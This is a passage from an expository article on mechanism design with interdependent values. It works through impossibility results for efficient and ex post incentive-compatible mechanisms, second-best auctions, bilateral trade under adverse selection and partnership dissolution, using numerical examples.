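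She ranks all reports the same way whenever f − s is the same. Apart from the kinks described above, the fridge must therefore be equally likely at (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). In an efficient mechanism, its chances would be 50% at the first point and 68% at the second.

Efficiency, by contrast, requires the fridge's chance to be equal at signals with the same 2f − s, such as (0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). To meet both requirements, a mechanism would have to keep that chance constant along every line with a slope of 1 and every line with a slope of 2. You can get from any signal to any other nearby by zigzagging along these lines, so the chance would have to be the same for all of Ann's signals.

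### The general proof

With more than two outcomes, the outcome probabilities no longer reduce to one number, and the proof needs some calculus. For a given agent, let s(k) be the part of its signal that concerns outcome k. As in the last section, a unit of s(k) raises the agent's own value for k by a(k) and everybody's total value for k by A(k). Let q(k) be the interim probability of k, the chance the agent assigns to k when it averages over the others' signals.

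Suppose the agent's true signal is s and it reports r. Its expected utility is the sum, over all outcomes k, of

a(k) · s(k) · (the probability of k after report r),

plus an amount that depends only on r. That amount covers the payments and whatever the other agents' signals add to the agent's value. This step relies on independence, because otherwise the agent's true signal would affect its beliefs about the others, and so the probabilities.

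For each report, then, expected utility is a linear function of the true signal. In an incentive-compatible mechanism, an honest agent gets the maximum of these functions, V(s), at every s. V is convex, and its slope in the direction of s(k) is a(k)·q(k), just as the slope of bidder 1's utility was its chance of winning. The probabilities therefore determine V up to a constant, so the designer cannot solve the problem by changing the payments.

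Because these slopes all belong to one function, they must fit together. The rate at which the slope in s(k) changes as s(m) rises must equal the rate at which the slope in s(m) changes as s(k) rises:

a(k) · ∂q(k)/∂s(m) = a(m) · ∂q(m)/∂s(k).

Jehiel and Moldovanu compare this with climbing a mountain, where the height you gain doesn't depend on the path you take. In the housemates' example, the gain does depend on the path. Suppose Ann's signal changes from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.5). For honest reporting to be optimal, her utility must rise by the sum of the small gains along the way, each equal to the rise in her value for an outcome times that outcome's probability. With the efficient probabilities, the total is 0.0955 if f rises first and 0.1048 if s rises first. Her utility at (0.3, 0.5) would need two different values, so no payments can make honest reporting optimal.

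Efficiency imposes its own link between the probabilities. Raising s(m) slightly makes outcome m better overall at the rate A(m). It takes probability away from k only at those signals of the other agents where k and m are tied for best. Let B be the density of such signals. Then

∂q(k)/∂s(m) = −A(m) · B and ∂q(m)/∂s(k) = −A(k) · B.

Substituting these into the previous equation and cancelling B, which is positive if the others' signals can produce such ties, gives the congruence condition:

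**a(k) / a(m) = A(k) / A(m).**

The left side is the agent's private trade-off between the two parts of its signal, and the right side is society's. For Ann, the private ratio of fridge to sofa is 1/1 = 1, and the social ratio is (1 + 1)/(1 + 0) = 2.

Jehiel and Moldovanu later found a shortcut for the efficiency half of the proof. If every agent's own payoff equaled the total value, everyone would report honestly to a mechanism that picked the efficient outcome, even without payments. The slopes of V would then have to satisfy the same consistency condition, with A(k) in place of a(k). The efficient probabilities are the same in this imaginary case as in the real one, so they must satisfy both equations, which is possible only if the ratios agree.

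Efficiency can fail even if only one agent has a signal with two or more dimensions. The signal does not need a separate number for every outcome, and values need not be linear. Jehiel and Moldovanu explain that without linearity the condition for efficiency becomes local, so that at each signal the private trade-off must match the social one on average over the cases in which the two outcomes tie.

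### Which valuations escape?

Jehiel and Moldovanu describe the failure as generic, meaning that the weights that satisfy the congruence condition form a closed set of measure zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would satisfy it with probability zero. In the housemates' example, suppose Ben's value for the sofa rises by w for each unit of Ann's opinion of it, where w was zero before. The social ratio is then 2/(1 + w), which equals the private ratio of 1 only if w is exactly 1.

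One exception is private values. If Ann's signal affects nobody else, A(k) equals a(k) for every outcome, so the two ratios are equal. The other is symmetry, in which each part of an agent's signal affects everyone's value equally. With N agents, A(k) is then N times a(k), so N cancels and the ratios are again equal.

Both are cases in which the agent's signal adds λ times as much to total value as to its own value, with the same positive λ for every outcome. An efficient mechanism is then easy to construct. Whatever outcome it chooses, it pays the agent

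(what the others' signals add to total value) / λ − (what the others' signals add to the agent's own value).

This makes the agent's utility equal to total value divided by λ, so the agent wants the efficient outcome and reports honestly. With private values, λ is 1 and the payment is the others' total value, as in a VCG mechanism. If λ were negative, the ratios would still match, but the construction would fail because the agent's interests would be opposed to everyone else's.

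Symmetry in this sense concerns how widely one agent's information matters, not whether the agents are alike. The bidders in Maskin's example are identical, yet no efficient auction exists for them.

Some auctions of several objects can also be efficient, even though each bidder's signal has several dimensions, because the problem splits into a one-dimensional problem for each object. Jehiel and Moldovanu consider two bidders and two objects, A and B. Each bidder has one estimate for each object, and its value for an object depends partly on the rival's estimate for that object. Two separate second-price auctions are efficient if the value of the pair is the sum of the two values and a bidder's estimate affects its own value more than it affects the rival's value. If a bidder values the pair at more or less than the sum, the efficient winner of A also depends on the estimates for B, and in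 general no mechanism is efficient, even one that accepts bids on packages.

"Generic" means that the result holds for almost all possible weights, which doesn't determine how often real decisions come close to an exception. Private values are a measure-zero case, yet values at a charity dinner may be so nearly private that the difference hardly matters. In the earlier example with b = 0.01, the valuation fails the condition but almost nothing is lost. The theorem establishes that some loss occurs, but not how large it is. A later section covers bounds on the loss.

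### What is the best a mechanism can do?

If full efficiency is impossible, the natural goal is a mechanism that achieves the highest expected total value of any incentive-compatible mechanism. Economists call such a mechanism second-best or constrained efficient. Dasgupta and Maskin find one for many single-object auctions by reducing each bidder's signal to one number. This loses no information the auctioneer could use, because a bidder behaves the same way for all signals that reduce to the same number.

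Take Maskin's example, with every private and common part independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each bidder's summary is t = p + c, and on average half of it is the common part. Given both summaries, the expected values are therefore

w₁ = t₁ + 0.5·t₂ and w₂ = t₂ + 0.5·t₁.

These have the same form as the two-bidder example in the earlier sections, with t in place of s. Single crossing holds, so the generalized Vickrey auction gives the object to the bidder with the higher t. The winner's private part averages 0.617, compared with 0.667 if the auction were fully efficient and 0.5 if the winner were picked at random. The second-best auction thus achieves 70% of the possible improvement over random selection.

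The reduction also works when there are only two outcomes, as with the fridge and the sofa, where Ann could report f − s. Jehiel and Moldovanu add that it works with more outcomes if each agent cares about only two possibilities, such as winning and losing.

If an agent cares about three or more outcomes, its information generally can't be reduced to one summary in this way. Each pair of outcomes has its own family of lines along which the agent's preference between the two stays constant, and there is no obvious way to combine these families. The designer then has to search through all the probability rules that could come from a convex utility function, a problem Jehiel and Moldovanu called difficult and left to future work. Even the direction of the distortion is hard to predict. In earlier models of the licensing problem, each firm had only one private cost, and the second-best industry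 was biased towards a single producer when raising public money was costly. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that if firms have two private costs, a mechanism can lead to too little competition for some combinations of costs and too much for others. The overall bias depends on how likely each combination is.

### Assumptions behind the proof

Jehiel and Moldovanu call independence their most seriously restrictive assumption. If signals are correlated, bidder 1 in Maskin's example may hold different beliefs about its rival after observing (4, 2) than after observing (2, 4), and a designer can then distinguish the two signals with payments that depend on the rival's report. They suspected from the start that this would allow some efficient mechanisms, and a later section examines whether it does. Independence does not matter if only one agent has private information, as in the first version of the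 housemates' example, because that agent has no other signals to form beliefs about.

The proof also assumes that an agent can pretend to have any other signal. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) describes efficient mechanisms for a setting where agents can't always do this because they differ in which possible events they have thought of. One example is a reverse auction, where suppliers compete to do a job. One agent's awareness can change what others think the outcome is worth, so values are interdependent. An agent can keep quiet about an event it has thought of, but it can't report one that has never occurred to it, so the designer has fewer misreports to deter. The paper also assumes that values are private once everyone is aware of the same events.

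## What survives if truth-telling must be best whatever the others know?

The second-best auction for Maskin's example gives the object to the bidder with the higher p + c. Its price rule relies on the common part making up half of that sum on average. If the share is really 70%, the winner pays 1.5 times the rival's sum for an object worth its own sum plus 0.7 times the rival's, so a bidder who would narrowly lose gains by exaggerating. Any Bayesian mechanism can go wrong like this if the designer misjudges what the agents believe about one another.

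An ex post incentive compatible mechanism avoids the problem because its incentives do not depend on beliefs. Feng, Niemeyer and Wu point out in *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers* (2023) that committees and legislatures especially need this, since they use the same procedure for many decisions and their members know different things each time. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris showed in 2005 that if payments are possible and only one outcome is acceptable for each combination of signals, a rule that works for every possible belief must be ex post incentive compatible.

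In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) proved that if signals are multidimensional and values are interdependent and generic, the only deterministic rules that make truth-telling best whatever the others know are constant, meaning they choose the same outcome regardless of what the agents report.

### Why the agents cannot agree on a boundary

With ex post incentives, a mechanism amounts to posted prices. Each agent faces a price for each outcome, and that price can depend on the others' reports but not on its own. The rule must choose an outcome that every agent likes best at the prices it faces. If the rule switches between two outcomes at some combination of signals, every agent must be indifferent between them there.

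An example from the 2006 paper has two bidders, one object that must go to one of them, and values

v₁ = p₁ + c₁·c₂ and v₂ = p₂ + c₁·c₂.

Let T₂ be how much more bidder 2 pays if it wins than if it loses. T₂ can depend on p₁ and c₁ only. Start at a combination of signals where the winner changes, so both bidders are indifferent, and move along the boundary:

- If c₂ is 0.5, raising c₁ by 0.1 and lowering p₁ by 0.05 leaves bidder 1's value unchanged, so bidder 1 is still indifferent. Bidder 2's value has risen by 0.05, so T₂ must rise by 0.05 too.
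- If c₂ is 0.8, raising c₁ by 0.1 and lowering p₁ by 0.08 leaves bidder 1 indifferent, and T₂ must rise by 0.08.

Both requirements hold only if T₂ does not depend on c₁ and falls by one unit whenever p₁ rises by one unit. But if p₁ rises slightly from the boundary, bidder 1 wants the object because it is worth more, and bidder 2 wants it because it has become cheaper. They cannot both have it, so no such boundary exists and the winner must always be the same.

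The general proof compares what the abstract calls rates of information substitution. In the example, a unit of c₁ is worth c₂ units of p₁ to bidder 1. On the boundary, bidder 2 must make the same trade-off between c₁ and p₁ once bidder 2's price is included. The price can correct bidder 2's trade-off, but each signal of bidder 1 allows only one correction, which must work for every signal bidder 2 might have. These requirements form a system of differential equations that generic valuations do not satisfy.

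### Comparison with the 2001 theorem

The 2001 theorem excludes only the efficient rule, but it does so even under Bayesian incentive compatibility. Under the stronger requirement of ex post incentive compatibility, the 2006 theorem excludes every deterministic rule whose outcome depends on the agents' information.

The 2006 theorem also does not require signals to be independent, because their distribution has no effect on ex post incentives. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024) notes that impossibility results proved for independent signals extend to arbitrarily correlated ones under the ex post standard.

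Relaxing the standard slightly does not help much. In *Locally robust implementation and its limits*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu (2012) consider a designer who knows the agents' beliefs approximately, so honesty must be optimal for all beliefs close to some baseline, which may involve correlated signals. As in the last section, an agent's utility gain between two signals must not depend on the path between them. If this holds on average under one belief, and also under a belief that puts slightly more weight on one particular signal of the other agent, subtracting the two averages shows that it holds at that signal. The condition must therefore hold ex post. For two agents, two outcomes and almost all bilinear values, they conclude that no well-behaved rule meets the standard, including rules that choose at random with probabilities that vary smoothly with the signals.

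### Keeping the object

In the example, the seller had to hand over the object. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, showed that the result changes if the seller may keep it. The 2006 impossibility proof requires at least two agents to care about the difference between any two outcomes. But if bidders care only about what they get themselves, only bidder 1 cares whether bidder 1 wins or nobody does, so no one else has to be indifferent at the boundary between those outcomes.

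With the same values, the seller can offer the object to bidder 1 at a price of p₂ + c₂ and to bidder 2 at p₁ + c₁. If bidder 1 wants to buy, its value exceeds p₂ + c₂, which is at least bidder 2's value of p₂ + c₁·c₂. The object therefore never goes to the bidder with the lower value, and the two never both want to buy. Bikhchandani's general construction requires each bidder's signal to affect its own value at least as much as it affects the rival's value. This condition extends single crossing to signals with several parts.

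The seller keeps the object whenever the two values are close, and this can be expensive. Bikhchandani also considers prices of p₂ + c₂² and p₁ + c₁², which are lower and lead to more sales, but sometimes to the wrong bidder. If the signals are (0.5, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8), the object is worth 0.66 to bidder 1 and 0.56 to bidder 2, yet bidder 2 gets it. If all four numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the rules compare like this:

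| Rule | Chance of a sale | Average value achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient rule (not achievable) | 100% | 0.92 |
| Price of p + c² | 88% | 0.82 |
| Always give it to bidder 1 | 100% | 0.75 |
| Price of p + c | 61% | 0.60 |

The rule that never picks the wrong bidder does worse here than ignoring the bidders' information. Bikhchandani proves that the p + c² rule is undominated, meaning that no other ex post mechanism does at least as well for all signals and better for some. But it achieves only about 40% of the possible improvement over always choosing bidder 1.

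The exception disappears if bidders care who else gets the object, or if the decision is about something they share.

### Values that separate

Some shared decisions also avoid the impossibility. *Ex-post implementation and preference aggregation via potentials* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu, 2008) studies separable values, where an agent's value is the sum of one part that depends on its own signal and another that depends on the others' signals. The designer can cancel the second part with a payment, which in effect leaves private values.

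Maskin's example is separable, since v₁ is (p₁ + c₁) + c₂. The seller can give the object to the bidder with the higher p + c and charge the winner the rival's p + c plus the rival's c. Bidder 1's gain from winning is then (p₁ + c₁) − (p₂ + c₂), so truthful reporting is optimal ex post. This auction picks the same winner as the second-best Bayesian auction, without relying on the average size of the common part. The ex post requirement therefore does not reduce efficiency here.

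The housemates' values are separable too. If Ann receives x when they buy the fridge and y when they buy the sofa, and Ben receives s when they buy the sofa, both want the fridge exactly when f + x exceeds s + y. The efficient rule compares 2f + x with s + y. A designer can give Ann's opinions more weight but must still count f and s equally, and so cannot implement the efficient rule. In general, the available rules maximise a weighted sum of the agents' own parts plus a fixed bonus for each outcome. The 2008 paper proves that if there are at least three outcomes and the agents' own parts can take any values, no other deterministic rule that can select every outcome is ex post incentive compatible.

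A broader class of valuations admits what the paper calls a cardinal potential, a single function that every agent maximises once payments are included, just as every agent maximises total value in a VCG mechanism. It exists if each agent's value, up to a scale factor, is a function shared by all agents plus a term that depends only on the others' signals. Suppose two firms value a joint project, rather than an object that only one of them can have, at p₁ + c₁·c₂ and p₂ + c₁·c₂. If each firm receives the other's p when the project goes ahead, both want to go ahead when p₁ + p₂ + c₁·c₂ is positive. The same formulas allowed no boundary in the auction, because there a higher c₁·c₂ made each bidder keener to take the object from the other. The rule is still not efficient, since total value includes c₁·c₂ twice.

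### Is the ex post standard too strict?

These exceptions all require the valuations to meet exact conditions, so a small change in the valuations can destroy them. The outcome need not get much worse, though. Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris (2011), in *The robustness of robust implementation*, take bidders whose values are p + εc₁c₂, where ε is tiny. If the seller must sell, only constant rules are ex post incentive compatible. But in a second-price auction, any bid outside the range from p to p + ε is weakly dominated, so the loss is less than ε whatever the bidders believe. When the values are close, the winner may depend on those beliefs, which an ex post rule does not allow. The 2005 equivalence between robustness and ex post incentives no longer holds once the designer accepts several nearly efficient outcomes.

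Another option is to require only that agents have no regrets after seeing what the mechanism makes public, as Laffont and Green (1987) do in *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem*. *Posterior Implementation vs Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) applies this requirement to the bidders with values p₁ + c₁·c₂ and p₂ + c₁·c₂, with uniform signals and a second-price auction that publishes only the bids. A bidder whose p + c/2 is between 0.5 and 1 bids that amount.

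Suppose bidder 1's signal is (0.4, 0.7), so it bids 0.75 and loses to a bid of 0.8. The rival's signal could have been anything on the line from (0.8, 0) to (0.3, 1). The average c on that line is 0.5, so bidder 1 estimates the object was worth 0.75 to it and does not regret losing. If it learned that the rival's signal was (0.3, 1), it would value the object at 1.1 and wish it had bid more.

This is a gain over constant rules, but the auction no longer works for all beliefs, because the bids depend on the uniform distribution. The standard would again be ex post if everyone's signals were published, and it would remain Bayesian if nothing were published. Laffont and Green analyzed the case of two agents and two outcomes. Harasha (2024), in *Private Posterior Implementation in Collective Decision Problems*, credits Axel Niemeyer with extending their analysis to any number of agents in 2022.

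### Decisions without money

Feng and colleagues show that without payments, ex post rules fail even when signals are one-dimensional. Two agents choose between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one worth θ₁ + β·θ₂ to agent 1 and θ₂ + β·θ₁ to agent 2. Each agent knows only its own θ, which lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose β is ½ and agent 1's signal is −0.2. Both agents prefer the risky option if agent 2's signal is 0.8, but only agent 2 does if it is 0.2. The rule must choose the same option in both cases, because otherwise agent 2 would always report whichever signal led to the risky one. Similar pairs of signals link all the other combinations of preferences, so the rule must be constant. Not even unanimity or dictatorship works, since a dictator who relied on its own signal would sometimes regret the choice after learning the other agent's signal.

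The argument works for any β strictly between 0 and 1. The general theorem needs only slight interdependence and slight disagreement near the points where an agent is indifferent. If β is 0 (private values) or 1 (identical values), choosing the risky option only when both agents prefer it is ex post incentive compatible.

Payments solve the problem in this example. If each agent receives (1 − β) times the other's signal when the risky option is chosen, that option is worth θ₁ + θ₂ to both, so they agree on the efficient choice.

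Lotteries can partly replace money, but not when there are only two options, because each agent then wants the highest possible chance of the one it prefers. Feng and colleagues add a third option, worth −1 to both agents, and construct a non-constant ex post rule that uses it as a punishment. The rule chooses this option with a probability that depends on the reports. The punishment uses up most of the benefit. If β is ½ and the signals are independent and uniform, the rule achieves about 12% of the gain from choosing efficiently between the safe and risky options.

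### Is the outcome unique?

Even when an ex post rule exists, the mechanism may also have inefficient equilibria, as the earlier two-bidder auction with single crossing does. In *Ex post implementation*, Bergemann and Morris (2008) ask when a designer can find a mechanism whose ex post equilibria all give the intended outcome. Their condition, ex post monotonicity, is always necessary, and it is sufficient in "economic" environments, roughly those where no outcome is ever the favourite of nearly all agents.

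The condition holds whenever single crossing holds and honesty is strictly better than lying. The paper shows that it also holds for the single-object auction with interdependent values. The inefficient equilibria therefore come from particular auction rules, and a designer can remove them by using a different mechanism. Ohashi (2012) extended the result to two agents.

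## Can two parties trade or divide a jointly owned asset efficiently?

Often they cannot, even if each party's signal is a single number and single crossing holds. When two parties bargain on their own, any payment one receives has to come from the other, and either can walk away.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that these two requirements, budget balance and voluntary participation, usually rule out efficient trade even under private values. Suppose a buyer's value v and a seller's value c are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so they should trade whenever v is above c. In a VCG mechanism, the buyer then pays c and the seller receives v, and an outsider covers the difference, which averages 1/6. No other efficient mechanism that both would join has a smaller average deficit. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026) show in *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* that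 the largest possible deficit in this example can fall from 1 to 1/4 while the average stays the same.

### When only the seller knows the quality

Interdependence can stop trade altogether. In George Akerlof's 1970 model of the market for "lemons" (bad used cars), sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers don't. Suppose quality q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the asset is worth q to the seller and 1.5q to the buyer. Both know that trade would always raise the asset's value by half.

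At a price of 0.6, the seller sells only if q is below 0.6. The average quality sold is then 0.3, which is worth 0.45 to the buyer, who loses 0.15 on average. The buyer also loses at any other price p up to 1, because the average quality sold is p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to the buyer. Above 1 every seller accepts, but the asset is still worth only 0.75 to the buyer on average. So the buyer offers nothing and the asset stays with the seller. Getting every seller to sell requires a price of 1, and therefore a subsidy of 0.25 to cover the buyer's average loss.

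In this example, schemes more elaborate than a single price also fail, such as those that offer a higher price with a lower chance of sale. William Samuelson studied such schemes in 1984. Let x(q) be the chance of a sale at quality q. A seller whose asset is worse by a small amount d can claim to have quality q, and would gain about d·x(q) more than a seller who really has it, because the asset given up is worth d less. For sellers to report honestly, their gain must therefore grow by about that much with each step down in quality. Averaged over all qualities, the seller's gain must be at least the average of q·x(q). The average total gain from trade is only half that, so the buyer must lose on average unless x(q) is zero at every quality. If the asset were worth 2q or more to the buyer, the gains from trade would cover what the seller must receive, and a price of 1 would work.

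The loss is smaller when the buyer's value depends less on quality. If the asset is worth 0.5 + 0.5q to the buyer, trade is still always efficient and a price of 1 is still too high for the buyer. But at a price of 2/3, the average quality sold is 1/3, which is worth 2/3 to the buyer. The parties then trade two times out of three and achieve 89% of the possible gains. A result in *Partnership dissolution with interdependent values* (Jehiel and Pauzner, 2006) implies that no unsubsidised mechanism does better here.

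Lotteries help if quality takes only a few values. Kunimoto and Zhang (2019), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, use an example from Myerson's 1991 textbook. With probability 0.2 the asset is good, worth 40 to the seller and 50 to the buyer. Otherwise it is bad, worth 20 to the seller and 30 to the buyer. The owner of a good asset won't sell for less than 40, and a buyer who doesn't know the quality will pay at most 0.2·50 + 0.8·30 = 34. They can still agree to let the seller choose between selling for 30 with certainty and a 50% chance of selling for 40. The owner of a bad asset expects to gain 10 either way and can take the sure sale, while the owner of a good asset chooses the lottery. This achieves 90% of the possible gains from trade. The rest is lost because good assets go unsold half the time, which deters owners of bad assets from claiming to have good ones.

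All of this assumes that the seller cannot prove the quality. A later section covers the case where the seller can, and another covers experiments in which people play the buyer, usually as a company making a takeover bid.

### When both sides know something

Now give the buyer a signal b and the seller a signal s, independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the asset be worth

b + γ·s to the buyer and s + γ·b to the seller.

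The number γ measures the interdependence. It is zero under private values, positive if good news for one party is good news for the other, and negative if it is bad news for the other, as when a survey shows that a shop's customers prefer one party's products to the other's. If γ is below 1, single crossing holds and the buyer should get the asset whenever b is above s.

Generalized Vickrey payments give both parties an incentive to report their signals truthfully. Each party's price is the value it would place on the asset if its own signal were at the threshold where trade just becomes efficient, so the buyer pays (1 + γ)·s and the seller receives (1 + γ)·b. Each then gains b − s from a trade, whatever γ is. Their combined gain is 2(b − s), but the trade creates only (1 − γ)(b − s), so the subsidy has to cover the remaining (1 + γ)(b − s).

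| γ | Average gains from efficient trade | Average subsidy needed | Share of the gains achievable without a subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.333 | 0 | 100% |
| −0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 97% |
| 0 (private values) | 0.167 | 0.167 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.317 | 5% |

Without a subsidy, the best the parties can do is trade only if b exceeds s by at least 0.25 under private values, or by at least 0.5 when γ is 0.5.

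The same comparison applies to other values and distributions. Suppose each party is charged the largest entry fee it would pay whatever its signal. An efficient, balanced and voluntary mechanism exists if and only if these fees cover the expected deficit from the payments that make honesty optimal. Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, credit Makowski and Mezzetti with the private-value version of this test in 1994. In the example the fees are zero, because a buyer with b = 0 and a seller with s = 1 never trade and so gain nothing from taking part. With interdependent values the test is the same, except that the generalized Vickrey payments replace the VCG ones.

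In *Partnerships, lemons, and efficient trade*, Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu (2003) trace how interdependence affects these payments and, through them, the budget. In an earlier version, they write that efficient trade is harder than under private values if each party's value increases in the other's signal, and easier if it decreases. Kunimoto and Zhang credit this paper and Thomas Gresik's 1991 work with the general finding that efficient voluntary trade is not incentive compatible when values are interdependent. Gresik also studied the best feasible mechanism.

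With positive interdependence, the exceptions are cases where the same party always values the asset more. Fieseler and colleagues note that trade can fail even then, as in the market for lemons, depending on the size of the gains. In another of Kunimoto and Zhang's examples, the asset is worth s + 0.5b to the seller and b + 3s to the buyer, so they should always trade. A fixed price of 1.25 achieves this. The most reluctant seller has s = 1 and expects the asset to be worth 1.25, while the most reluctant buyer has b = 0 and expects it to be worth 1.5. Single crossing fails here, since the seller's signal matters more to the buyer than to the seller, but efficient trade is still possible because the efficient outcome never changes. If the buyer's value were b + 2s, trade would still always be efficient, but the most reluctant buyer would pay only 1, and no fixed price would be acceptable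 to every seller and buyer.

It can also help if the seller has to commit to the mechanism before learning its own signal, while the buyer already knows hers. *Efficient Bilateral Trade under Sequential Revelation* (Liu, Lu and Shi, 2026) shows that this timing is enough for efficient trade under private values, but that interdependence can undo the result, depending on how the buyer's signal affects the seller's value in the cases where they trade. In the example with γ, a seller who doesn't yet know s will pay an entry fee equal to its whole expected gain, so the gains from trade have to cover only the buyer's share, which averages 1/6. Those gains are exactly 1/6 under private values, more if γ is negative and less if it is positive.

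### What accepting an offer reveals

Real negotiators seldom use generalized Vickrey payments. The simplest alternative is a fixed price that both sides can accept or refuse. Each side accepts under private values if the price suits its own value, but under interdependence it must also consider what the other side's acceptance would imply about the asset's value, because its own answer matters only if the other side accepts.

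Suppose the seller's signal s and the buyer's signal b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and each party values the asset at its own signal plus γ = 0.5 times the other's. The price is 0.75. A buyer who ignores what the seller's acceptance implies about s expects s to be 0.5 on average, values the asset at b + 0.25 and accepts if b is at least 0.5. A seller who reasons the same way accepts if s is at most 0.5. But s then averages only 0.25 when the seller accepts, so a buyer with b = 0.5 pays 0.75 for an asset worth 0.625 on average. If both parties account for what the other's acceptance implies, the buyer accepts only if b is at least 2/3 and the seller only if s is at most 1/3. They then trade one time in nine, although trade would be efficient half the time. With private values and a price of 0.5, they would trade one time in four.

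Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues (2025), in *Interdependent Bilateral Trade*, point out that this process of mutual revision may never settle, in which case a posted price has no equilibrium. They ask what share of total welfare, meaning the average value of the asset to whoever ends up with it, a balanced and voluntary mechanism can secure. This measure is more lenient than the gains from trade. In the lemons example, never trading gives an average value of 0.5 out of a possible 0.75, which is two-thirds of the welfare but none of the gains.

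Even so, if the buyer knows its own value exactly and the seller's value depends on both signals, there are valuation functions for which every Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism secures only an arbitrarily small share of the welfare. The buyer's acceptance suggests that its signal is high and that the asset is therefore worth keeping. If the seller knows its own value, it learns nothing about that value from the buyer's acceptance, and Dobzinski and colleagues find that a mechanism can then secure a share that falls only as the buyer becomes less well informed. If values are linear in the signals, as in the example with γ, a suitable posted price always secures at least some fixed share of the welfare.

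### Dividing a partnership

Private values are much less of an obstacle when the two parties already own the asset together. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) shows that when partners each know their own value for the whole asset, and these values are drawn independently from the same distribution, they can give the asset to whoever values it most, provided no single partner owns too large a share. A sole owner can only sell, and so has reason to exaggerate the asset's value. A partner with half may end up buying or selling, so the reasons to exaggerate and to understate partly cancel out.

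The linear example shows how much of this still holds when values are interdependent. Suppose partner 1 owns a share r of the asset and partner 2 owns the rest, and each partner's value for the whole asset is its own signal plus γ times the other's signal.

1. In an efficient mechanism, a partner with signal s gets the asset with probability s. For honesty to be optimal, its expected utility must rise with s at that rate, so it equals s²/2 plus a constant.
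2. If partner 1 refuses to take part, it keeps a share worth r·(s + γ/2) on average, which rises at the rate r. The hardest partner to satisfy is therefore one with s = r, and its constant must be at least r²/2 + γr/2. The same holds for partner 2 with 1 − r in place of r.
3. The asset is worth (2 + γ)/3 on average to the partner who should get it. The two s²/2 terms use up 1/3 of this, which leaves (1 + γ)/3 for the constants.

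Putting these together, efficient dissolution is possible if and only if

r² + (1 − r)² ≤ (2 − γ)/3.

Under private values, any ownership share between 21% and 79% allows efficient division. The range narrows to between 28% and 72% if γ is 0.2, and widens to between 9% and 91% if γ is −0.5. If γ is 0.5, only an equal split works, and if γ is higher, no split does. When r = 1, the partners are in the same position as the buyer and seller in the earlier table, and efficiency again requires γ to be −1 or less.

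With uniform signals, a little interdependence does little harm. But Fieseler and colleagues show that with other signal distributions, some partnerships cannot be dissolved efficiently under any division of shares, even if the common part of the values is arbitrarily small. Rare high signals produce this effect. If each partner's signal is close to 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and close to 1 in the other, the same calculation shows that equal shares allow efficient dissolution only if γ is at most about 0.01. The total loss is also small in this case, since the partners seldom value the asset very differently.

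### One informed partner

Equal shares lose their advantage when only one partner has private information. Jehiel and Pauzner consider a start-up owned by an inventor and a venture capital fund. The inventor has done most of the early work and knows how good the project is. The next stage may need either the fund's marketing skills or the inventor's technical skills, so one of them should take over completely.

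Suppose the whole firm is worth w to the inventor, who alone knows w, and 0.4 + 0.5w to the fund, with w uniform between 0 and 1. The fund should take over if w is below 0.8 and the inventor if it is above. For the inventor to switch from selling to buying at exactly that point, shares have to change hands at a price of 0.8 for the whole firm. The fund then loses whichever way the trade goes:

- When the inventor sells, w is below 0.8 and the firm is worth 0.6 to the fund on average, so it overpays by 0.2.
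- When the inventor buys, w is above 0.8 and the firm is worth 0.85 to the fund on average, so it sells for 0.05 too little.

The inventor sells in 80% of cases and buys in 20%. An efficient dissolution therefore needs a subsidy of 0.16 if the inventor starts with all the shares, 0.01 if the fund does, and 0.085, halfway between the two, if they start with equal shares. Jehiel and Pauzner prove that in such cases every initial division requires a subsidy for efficiency, and that the subsidy is smallest when one party owns everything. They assume that the inventor's value and the fund's rise together, that either might be the better owner, and that half the shares are worth half as much as the whole.

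Without a subsidy, the best mechanism for this example lets the inventor sell its shares at a price that values the whole firm at 0.53, buy the fund's shares at a price that values it at 0.87, or keep the current ownership. The loss relative to full efficiency is 0.018 if the inventor starts as sole owner, 0.001 if the fund does, and again somewhere in between if they share the firm. The parties would therefore do best to give the fund full ownership before the inventor learns w.

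This reverses the advice from the private-value case. Jehiel and Pauzner recall a proposal that the US Federal Communications Commission allocate radio spectrum by lottery and let the winners trade. Cramton and colleagues' result implies that selling the licences to a cartel jointly owned by the buyers would have allocated them better. With interdependent values and one informed partner, an early lottery for full ownership can do as well as keeping the shares divided, and choosing the right owner can do better.

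This result depends on the assumptions. If the fund's value were known, the inventor could buy or sell at that value, and efficiency would be possible with any division of shares. The same would be true if the fund's value fell as the inventor's rose, because the fund would then gain on every trade instead of losing. If a divided firm is worth much less than one with a single owner, for example because neither owner has enough reason to invest in it, both sides have more to gain from a deal, and some intermediate shares may allow an efficient one.

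In *How to Dissolve a Partnership*, Moldovanu concludes from this literature that unequal shares are the main obstacle to efficiency under private values, while unequal information plays a major role under interdependent values. When partners are informed in the same way, equal shares still minimize the required subsidy. Loertscher and Wasser found in 2019 that when partners' signals come from different distributions, the best shares are typically unequal, and it can be best for one partner to own everything.

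### When the alternative is a fight

In all these cases, a party that refuses a deal keeps what it already has. But in a dispute between states or a lawsuit, refusing a deal can lead to war or a trial, and each side's payoff from that may depend on what the other side knows. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who applied mechanism design to international crises, distinguish between private information about the costs of war and about strength.

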